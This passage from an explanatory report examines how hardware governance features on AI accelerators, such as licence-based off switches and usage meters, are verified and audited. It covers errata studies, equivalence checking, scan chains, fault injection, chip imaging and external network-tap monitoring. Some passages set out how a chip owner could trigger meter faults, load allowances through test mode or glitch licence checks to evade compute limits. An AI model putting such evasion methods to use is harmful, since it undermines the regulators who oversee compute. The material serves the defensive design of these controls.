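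A high detection rate on the Hack@DAC bugs would be weak evidence, because descriptions of them have been public since 2019 and may have been in the model's training data. Good alternatives are scarce. Saha, Tarek and colleagues (2023) noted in *LLM for SoC Security* that many of the bugs from such competitions are not open-source or are poorly documented.

False alarms matter as much as detection. Suppose a design has 1,000 modules, ten of which contain a bug, and a tool flags nine of those ten but also 5% of the sound modules. An engineer would have to inspect about 59 modules to find the nine bugs. That workload is manageable for one design and trivial for a block of 10,000 gates. It is much heavier if the tool is searching a whole accelerator for ungated routes, since even a small processor may have thousands of candidates.

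A language model that writes assertions by reading faulty RTL may also describe the fault as correct behaviour. For the two-port meter from the section on coverage, it could write that the count rises by one whenever port A, port B or both fire. The design satisfies this assertion in every cycle, so a model checker would prove it without revealing the fault. A language model that works from the specification alone avoids this problem, but it can't supply a requirement missing from the specification unless it recognises the gap from other designs.

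### Errors in chips already on sale

Manufacturers publish lists of errata, which are design errors that they or their customers discover after a chip's release. These bugs occurred naturally and survived professional verification.

Verification removes the great majority of bugs before a chip ships. MIT's lecture slides *12 Fuzzing* cite about 8,000 bugs designed into Intel's Pentium 4. Sarangi wrote in 2007 that manufacturers found tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it. If 100 of the Pentium 4's bugs reached customers, Intel had caught almost 99%.

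These numbers allow a very rough estimate for an off switch. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and about one bug for every 5,000 of them. At that density, one of Petrie's blocks would begin with about eight bugs, and if 1% of them escaped detection, roughly one block design in ten would reach customers with an error. The true figure could be much lower, because a small block is easier to check than a processor, or much higher, because many of a processor's transistors are in repetitive memory, which leaves little room for mistakes. The estimate also counts only errors that someone noticed.

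The most systematic study of errata is *RemembERR*, a database of all published errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. It started with 2,563 entries. Many described the same bug in several generations of chips, and removing the duplicates left 1,128 distinct errata, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Some bugs persisted through 11 generations.

Two researchers independently classified each erratum by its triggers, operating mode and effects. They found that 49% of the errata need at least two different types of trigger, so tests that vary one condition at a time would miss them. The most frequent triggers were writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling, in which the processor slows down to save power or stay cool.

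These are good reasons to test a usage meter while its settings and power state are changing, as well as during a steady workload. The illustrative coverage list in an earlier section has no bin for a configuration write during throttling, and the findings in *RemembERR* suggest adding one. Processors' performance counters, the existing hardware most similar to a usage meter, also depend on configuration registers, which set what they count and when.

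*ISAAC* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to generate processor tests and runs them in parallel on FPGAs, gives an example of a bug that appears only under narrow conditions. One of AMD's Zen 3 processors may fail to raise a debug exception, the signal that tells a programmer that a watched event has happened, when it writes misaligned data across the boundary between two 4-kilobyte areas of memory. The failure also requires certain rare internal timing conditions. A meter with a similar bug would occasionally miss an operation, and a test that only exercised every line of code would be unlikely to reveal it.

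*ISAAC* concludes that known bugs often have triggers that basic coverage metrics don't capture. It recommends learning from old bugs to catch similar ones, and running many more tests to find new kinds of bugs. Designers of governance features could only partly follow the first recommendation. Nobody has sold an off switch like Petrie's, for example, so its designers would have to learn from the errata of other circuits.

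Manufacturers don't always fix the errors they publish. *RemembERR* found no suggested workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's. These bugs were not necessarily serious, since a manufacturer may decide that a rare fault isn't worth a workaround. When a manufacturer can't work around a serious error, replacing the chips is expensive. Sarangi gives the best-known example, a division error in the original Pentium that led to a $475 million recall.

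Published chip errors also include flaws in security circuits. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* describes one in processors made by its competitor AMD. These processors have a highly privileged operating mode whose program sits in a protected area of memory. During start-up, a setting called TClose redirects certain accesses from this area to ordinary memory. An attacker could switch TClose back on after the firmware had locked the protected area, and so run their own program with the highest privileges.

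The lock worked, but one setting that could defeat it remained changeable. An off switch could fail in the same way if its designers locked the allowance register but not, for example, a test setting that replaces the allowance with a fixed number. Verifying the register alone would not reveal this flaw, but comparing two runs with different settings might, if the engineer let the test setting differ between runs.

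### How often the first chips are good enough

Siemens EDA, which sells verification software and emulators, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on manufactured chips and the rest on FPGAs. Many of the participants worked on processors, GPUs or AI accelerators.

First-silicon success is the share of projects whose first manufactured chips were good enough for production. Siemens EDA reported that it fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026. Most survey participants said their projects needed several rounds of manufacture.

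About 16 people make up the 5%. The participants were not a random sample, so the figure could have fallen because a larger share of them worked on difficult chips, even if no type of project had become less successful. In a random sample of the same size, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone would not explain the fall.

Comparisons with earlier years are weaker still. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster of Siemens EDA puts the first-time success rate at about 30% historically, then 24%, then 14%. The fall from 24% to 14% coincides with a change in how the survey recruits participants. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the survey used industry mailing lists until 2022 and has used a commercial sample provider since 2024. The company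 advises against treating numbers from before and after the change as equivalent, so some of the fall may reflect a difference in who answered.

Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of repeat manufacture, but survey participants also report problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security. A low success rate therefore doesn't mean that verification missed a logic error in 95% of projects. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that logic and functional errors were still the leading type of flaw in the 2024 survey, but their share was stable or falling. Problems with yield (the proportion of chips that come out of the factory working), reliability, safety and security were becoming more common.

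Clarke also reports that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods needed fewer repeats, but the companies that use these methods may also have more experienced engineers or larger budgets. Siemens EDA profits if customers conclude that they need better tools, but it says that the 2026 study doesn't establish a cause for the decline.

If a company is going to make a second version of a chip anyway, it can correct a fault in a governance feature such as the off switch at little extra cost, provided that someone finds the fault in the first chips. Those chips run at full speed, so engineers can use them for tests that are impractical in simulation. The 64-bit meter from an earlier section would wrap around on the first day, and a 30-day licence would expire in 30 days instead of the years it would take in simulation. But the company would have to run these tests before approving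 the chip for production, and if the chip trains models correctly, the company has no commercial reason to delay.

### Where the evidence agrees

None of these sources gives the probability that a thoroughly verified off switch still has a fault. The planted-bug experiments have a known number of bugs, but people chose which bugs to plant. Errata lists describe real bugs, but omit any that nobody noticed or the manufacturer didn't publish. The survey covers whole projects, including commercial AI chips, but it relies on participants' own reports and mixes design errors with manufacturing problems.

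These sources all suggest that many faults involve interactions between parts. Some of the Hack@DAC bugs came from overlapping address ranges or from decisions that firmware makes, and half of the errata in *RemembERR* need more than one type of trigger. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) says that a complete product can fail even when each block is correct, coverage is complete and every formal property passes. The company has no measurement that isolates this effect, but the claim is consistent with the other evidence.

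A team that spends most of its verification budget on the governance block itself would therefore probably miss the more likely faults, such as those in the block's interactions with power management or the debug port.

### When the user is looking for the fault

Most buyers want a processor to work and may never notice a bug that occurs once a month under unusual conditions, so the manufacturer can reasonably leave it unfixed. But the owner of a chip with a usage meter may want the meter to fail, and may be able to create the conditions that trigger a bug in it.

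Suppose a meter stops counting for 100 cycles whenever a program writes to a certain configuration register while the chip is throttling. If this happens by accident once a minute on a 1.5 GHz chip, the meter misses about one part in 900 million of the work. An owner who knows about the bug can turn down the cooling to make the chip throttle, then run a program that writes to the register every 200 cycles, so that the meter misses half of the work. Throttling slows the chip, but the owner may accept that if it keeps a training run's metered total below a legal threshold.

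The chip's owner can control the common triggers in *RemembERR*. Someone with physical possession can change the cooling and power supply, and someone who controls the computer around the chip can usually change many of its settings. The rate of a governance fault in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how much it would matter, because the owner may be able to make a rare fault happen often.

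Published errata can help such an owner. In 2022 AMD fixed an error in its Zen 2 processors that could discard changes to registers while a program was running. Ormandy's *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers* describes a reliable way to reproduce the error by forcing the processor to run the instruction that saves those registers. Customers can use such a method to check whether an ordinary bug affects their machines, but a method of reproducing a fault in a meter would give the owner a way to evade the rules.

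A manufacturer could report such faults only to the regulator, but it would have to learn about them first. Many errata become known because something goes wrong for a customer. A data centre's owner will quickly report an off switch that wrongly shuts it down, but has no reason to report one that lets chips run without a licence. A list of known faults in an off switch would therefore underrepresent those that benefit users, and a short list would be little evidence that the switch can't be evaded. A regulator could partly correct this by paying outsiders to search for faults, as chip companies already do for security bugs.

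AMD could repair the Zen 2 error with microcode, low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update after sale. Petrie's block cannot be repaired this way, so an evasion method an outsider discovers in its circuits would keep working on every chip already sold.

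## From a verified design to a chip that others can trust

The tests and proofs described so far apply to RTL, which a factory cannot manufacture directly. Software must translate it into gates, engineers add circuits for factory testing, and the manufacturer writes keys and firmware into the finished chips. Any of these steps can introduce a fault after the off switch has passed every earlier check.

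### Comparing the gates with the code

Engineers look for translation errors with equivalence checking, which tries to prove that two versions of a circuit behave the same. The checker pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the gate netlist. It assumes that paired registers hold the same value now, and uses a solver to check whether any input could make them differ in the next cycle. A 64-bit allowance requires 64 of these checks, one per bit. The checker compares the outputs in the same way. If the solver proves that no input can cause a difference, and both versions start in the same state, they match in every later cycle by induction.

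*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes such comparisons as routine, both for checking gates against RTL and for checking late changes to a design. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) points out that they get harder when the synthesis program restructures a circuit extensively. For instance, the program may move a register to the other side of some logic to make the chip faster, which leaves the register without an exact counterpart in the RTL.

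Arithmetic is also difficult here, which matters for a block that mostly checks signatures. *RTLREX* (2026) handles hard cases by combining smaller proofs. One of its examples is a netlist with 830 input bits that adds up 13 products. The tool builds an intermediate circuit, then separately proves that this circuit matches the netlist and that it matches the RTL.

Simulation can supplement these proofs. In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) ran the RTL and gate-level versions of designs on the same mutated inputs and compared the results. They found seven new synthesis bugs in three processors and one cryptographic circuit. They also used a corrupted cell library, the file that describes the available gates, to produce an altered processor that a leading commercial equivalence checker accepted. An equivalence check is therefore more convincing if a second team repeats it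 with other tools and a library from an independent source.

Even a perfect equivalence check can't find faults in the RTL itself, such as the double-counted licence.

### Test circuits that arrive late

Factories have to find chips with manufacturing defects, but normal operation exercises too few of the circuits. Engineers therefore connect the registers into scan chains. In test mode, a tester can shift any values into the registers, run the chip for a cycle and shift the results out. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) places the insertion of scan chains after the check that the gates match the RTL.

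If the allowance register is part of a scan chain, anyone who can enter test mode can load an allowance without a licence. The proofs about the RTL don't cover this, because the RTL has no scan chain. A second equivalence check after the scan chain is inserted usually doesn't cover it either, because engineers normally hold the test-mode signal at 0 so that the versions with and without the scan chain match.

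A model checker can cover test mode if the engineer runs it on the final netlist and lets the test-mode signal take any value. It will then report that the allowance can rise without a licence. The designers could leave the block's registers out of the scan chain and give the block a self-test that reports only pass or fail, though this may make some defects harder to locate. Or they could add a fuse that the factory blows after testing to disable test mode permanently. Engineers can prove before tape-out that blowing the fuse disables test mode, but someone has to test each finished chip to confirm that the factory blew it.

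### What the code does not describe

Some of an off switch's security depends on physics or on data that the chip receives later.

| What the RTL leaves out | Possible check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the nonces | Simulate the electrical noise, then collect nonces from real blocks | An estimate before tape-out, a real test on the first chips |
| Voltage and laser faults | Flip bits in an emulated design, analyse the layout, then attack real chips | The first two before tape-out, the last one after |
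| Keys written after manufacture | Ask each chip to sign a test message | At the factory or later |
| Later firmware | Prove the property for any firmware, or check each version | Before tape-out, or before each release |

Petrie's nonces come from a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters (gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0). The signal never settles, and thermal noise makes each trip around the loop slightly shorter or longer, so its value at a given moment is hard to predict. RTL contains neither noise nor delays, so engineers replace the oscillator in simulation with a substitute that supplies the numbers. Petrie cites a ring-oscillator generator with only 70 transistors, and suggests combining several sources so that an attacker can't bias the nonce by influencing one of them.

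If the noise is so weak that a nonce has only 32 unpredictable bits, and all blocks draw from the same 4.3 billion values, an owner could reuse old licences as easily as with the faulty 32-bit comparison in the section on simulation. Testers can find this fault by collecting nonces from a finished block and looking for repeats. The first repeat would appear after about 82,000 nonces on average. Testers would have to repeat the test at different temperatures and voltages, because the owner controls both.

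Output tests can't expose a random number generator whose output only looks random, such as one that encrypts a running count with a secret key, so someone has to inspect the circuit itself.

Petrie's alternative block needs no randomness because it records each licence in an antifuse. But writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable the source. The count of recorded licences would then stay the same, so the last licence would work again. A designer could make the block read back the new count before it credits the licence, and engineers could verify that rule in the RTL.

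For voltage and laser faults, *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) describes a procedure that engineers can use before the layout exists. They choose the critical signals, attach assertions to them, decide where and when to inject faults, run the design on an emulator, and record every violation. Suppose a block has 1,000 register bits and takes 1,376 cycles to check a message, like Forzani's switch. Testing each single-bit flip in each cycle would take about 1.4 million runs. A 10 MHz emulator could do them in just over three minutes, not counting setup for each run. Testing every pair of flips would take the same emulator about four years.

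A real voltage spike may disturb many neighbouring gates at once, and which ones depends on the layout. The emulated faults can therefore help find weak points early, but they are poor evidence that the block resists glitching.

Synthesis can also remove protection against faults. Petrie suggests giving a block several copies of its allowance counter so that changing one isn't enough. In an undisturbed chip these copies always hold the same number, so a synthesis program may merge them to save space. The equivalence checker will accept the merged circuit, because it behaves differently from the original only when someone disturbs the chip. Engineers have to tell the program to keep the copies, then check that they are still in the final netlist.

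Keys raise a different problem, because all chips made from the same masks have the same wiring. The authoriser's public key can be the same on every chip, but each usage meter needs its own private key for signing reports. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks also need secrets. One shares a 256-bit key with the authoriser. Another shares 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random.

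Someone has to write such secrets into the chips after manufacture. RTL verification can show that a circuit never sends out its key, whatever the key is, but it can't show that the factory wrote the right key or kept no copy. A test signature reveals a wrong key, but no test of the chip can show whether the factory kept a copy. If the meter generates its own key, the factory doesn't need to handle it, but the key's secrecy then depends on the random number generator.

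Firmware may change many times during a chip's life. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which power a controller with access to everything on the GPU. Engineers can make a proof cover every later version of the firmware by letting its outputs take any value, as with the arbitrary box in the section on formal proof. This approach suits Petrie's blocks, which treat everything outside them as untrusted.

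It doesn't suit the rules of a guarantee processor, because those rules are software. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough designated parties approve it. That limits who can change the rules, but each new version still needs its own check for mistakes. They also warn that attackers often time voltage glitches for when a chip checks its firmware's signature.

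### Who can do the checking

Most of these checks require the RTL, the netlist or the layout, which a regulator or a rival state may never see. A manufacturer could also show outsiders one design and produce another. Buyers may fear hidden logic that spies on them or shuts down their chips, while a regulator may fear hidden logic that lets favoured owners avoid the meter.

| Option | What outsiders can learn | What they still have to trust |
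|---|---|---|
| Open-source root of trust | How the governance circuit works | That the chip contains this circuit and no path around it |
| Confidential audit | An auditor's verdict on the whole design | The auditor, and that the factory received the same files |
| Proofs that others can re-run | That a particular design has the stated properties | That the properties are sufficient and the factory received this design |
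| Imaging of sampled chips | What those chips contain, as far as the images show it | That the other chips are the same |

OpenTitan's developers publish test results as well as RTL, so outsiders can judge how well the design was checked. Petrie and Aarne argue that a small guarantee processor could be open-source without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Security blocks scattered across the accelerator could be public too, but showing that no useful path bypasses them requires the rest of the accelerator's design.

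A confidential audit could cover this, and a domestic regulator might be able to demand one, but arranging one between rivals is much harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets. They expect the companies and their governments to resist any inspection that might reveal those secrets.

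Proofs reduce the need to trust an auditor's judgement. *RTLREX* uses the open-source programs Yosys, ABC and Z3, so anyone with the two versions of a circuit can repeat its equivalence proofs. But for most of an accelerator, outsiders won't have either version. At tape-out, the company could at least publish a hash of the final files, a short number that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later use the hash to show which files they examined, though this wouldn't prove that the factory used those files.

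### Looking at the silicon

Only examining finished chips can show what the factory made. A leading-edge chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no technique for imaging one without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

Petrie therefore suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample. If someone altered 10,000 chips out of a million (1%), which is the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie wants to prevent, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 0.1% were altered, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. These figures assume that the examiners recognise every alteration they see. Sampling is also inadequate if a single altered chip is enough to cause the harm, for example by exposing confidential data from a whole group of chips.

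Infrared imaging is cheaper and leaves the chip intact, because silicon lets infrared light through. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a blog post by one of the Baochip-1x's designers, tests how well infrared imaging can find hidden memory. The Baochip-1x is a small processor chip made with 22-nanometre technology. Its RTL is mostly open source, so anyone can compare the memory in the images with the memory in the code.

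| Change to the chip's memory | Can infrared imaging detect it? |
|---|---|
| An extra block of memory | Yes, even with simple home equipment |
| An extra column in an existing block | Yes, because each column needs visible supporting circuits |
| An extra row, added in the netlist | Probably, because it also enlarges the circuit that selects rows |
| An extra row, custom-made at the factory | Probably at 22 nanometres, but not certainly |
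| A single memory cell | No, the cells are too small to see |

The number of memory blocks in the Baochip matched the source code. According to the post, an attacker could hide several kilobytes in an uninspected chip but at most a few dozen bytes in an inspected one. Destructive electron microscopy could then settle suspicious cases.

That reduction helps someone who wants to rule out hidden programs. It helps less with an off switch, because an allowance takes up only eight bytes and a 256-bit key takes up only 32. Someone could also weaken a licence check by changing a few gates without adding any memory, and the post doesn't claim that infrared images would reveal this. Data-centre accelerators have much smaller circuit features than the Baochip, so infrared images of them would show less.

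Harack and colleagues note that examiners can reliably image simple chips with much larger features. A separate guarantee processor could be made with an older process that produces such features, though it would run more slowly. Security blocks inside an accelerator, however, have to be made with the same process as the rest of the accelerator.

### Monitoring the cables instead

Some researchers conclude that rival states shouldn't rely on such chips at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published the most detailed version of this position in 2026. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya recommends that the field strongly de-prioritise accelerators and general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust.

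Nobody can prove that an advanced chip has not been tampered with. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of transistors can sabotage a circuit without changing its layout, and this kind of change is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya says that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

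Time is another reason, since new AI hardware takes years and Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. Even a perfect usage meter would also be insufficient for some agreements, because its total wouldn't show whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

Cankaya's proposal monitors the data centre from outside the chips:

1. Network taps copy the data that enter and leave a group of servers, and compute hashes of them.
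2. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the data.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Each side provides a computer that it trusts, and a third party provides another. All three repeat the original AI computation and check the result.
5. A verdict leaves the sealed environment only if the computers agree.

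Both sides only have to inspect simple components, such as glass fibre splitters, and the checking effort doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. If 3,000 randomly chosen computations all pass, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all computations were false, provided that a check always catches a false one.

This approach requires much more control over the building. Guards or sensors have to monitor who enters, what they touch and whether servers send out hidden radio signals. Cankaya thinks the system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these figures are targets because nobody has built the system. Some parts don't exist yet, including a filter in fixed circuitry that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and power-line filters suitable for mass production.

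Repeating a computation exactly also requires records of the software, the type of hardware and how the work was divided among chips. In a comment on the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader argued that this would force companies to re-engineer everything they run. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this but still argued that training is harder and that false alarms could give cheaters an excuse. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and adding training later.

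Another reader objected that the system can't detect violations in a data centre the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed that states need a way to track chips, but left that out of the proposal. Network taps can't disable a smuggled chip, whereas an off switch could stop it once its licences ran out.

Petrie and Aarne, writing before Cankaya's paper appeared, address some of the same doubts. They propose comparing the guarantee processor's open-source design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or building the processor from FPGAs, whose regular structure may make tampering easier to spot. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. They argue for putting control inside the hardware mainly because it lets an owner make credible promises about future use, which records of past computations can't do.

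These measures help more with the guarantee processor than with the accelerator around it, and they don't remove the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. To save time, they consider replacing an existing part, such as the network card through which an accelerator exchanges data with other servers. Cankaya would put a tap close to the same place.

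Cankaya's system still needs verified circuits, because each side has to trust its own devices. Cankaya wants the critical ones to be simple enough for formal verification, and cites a prototype that checks another processor's work and was written in 3,543 lines of hardware code. Parfait's signing device has about four times as much hardware code, so a proof looks realistic. Each state could also have its devices made domestically, without having to convince its rival that they are sound.
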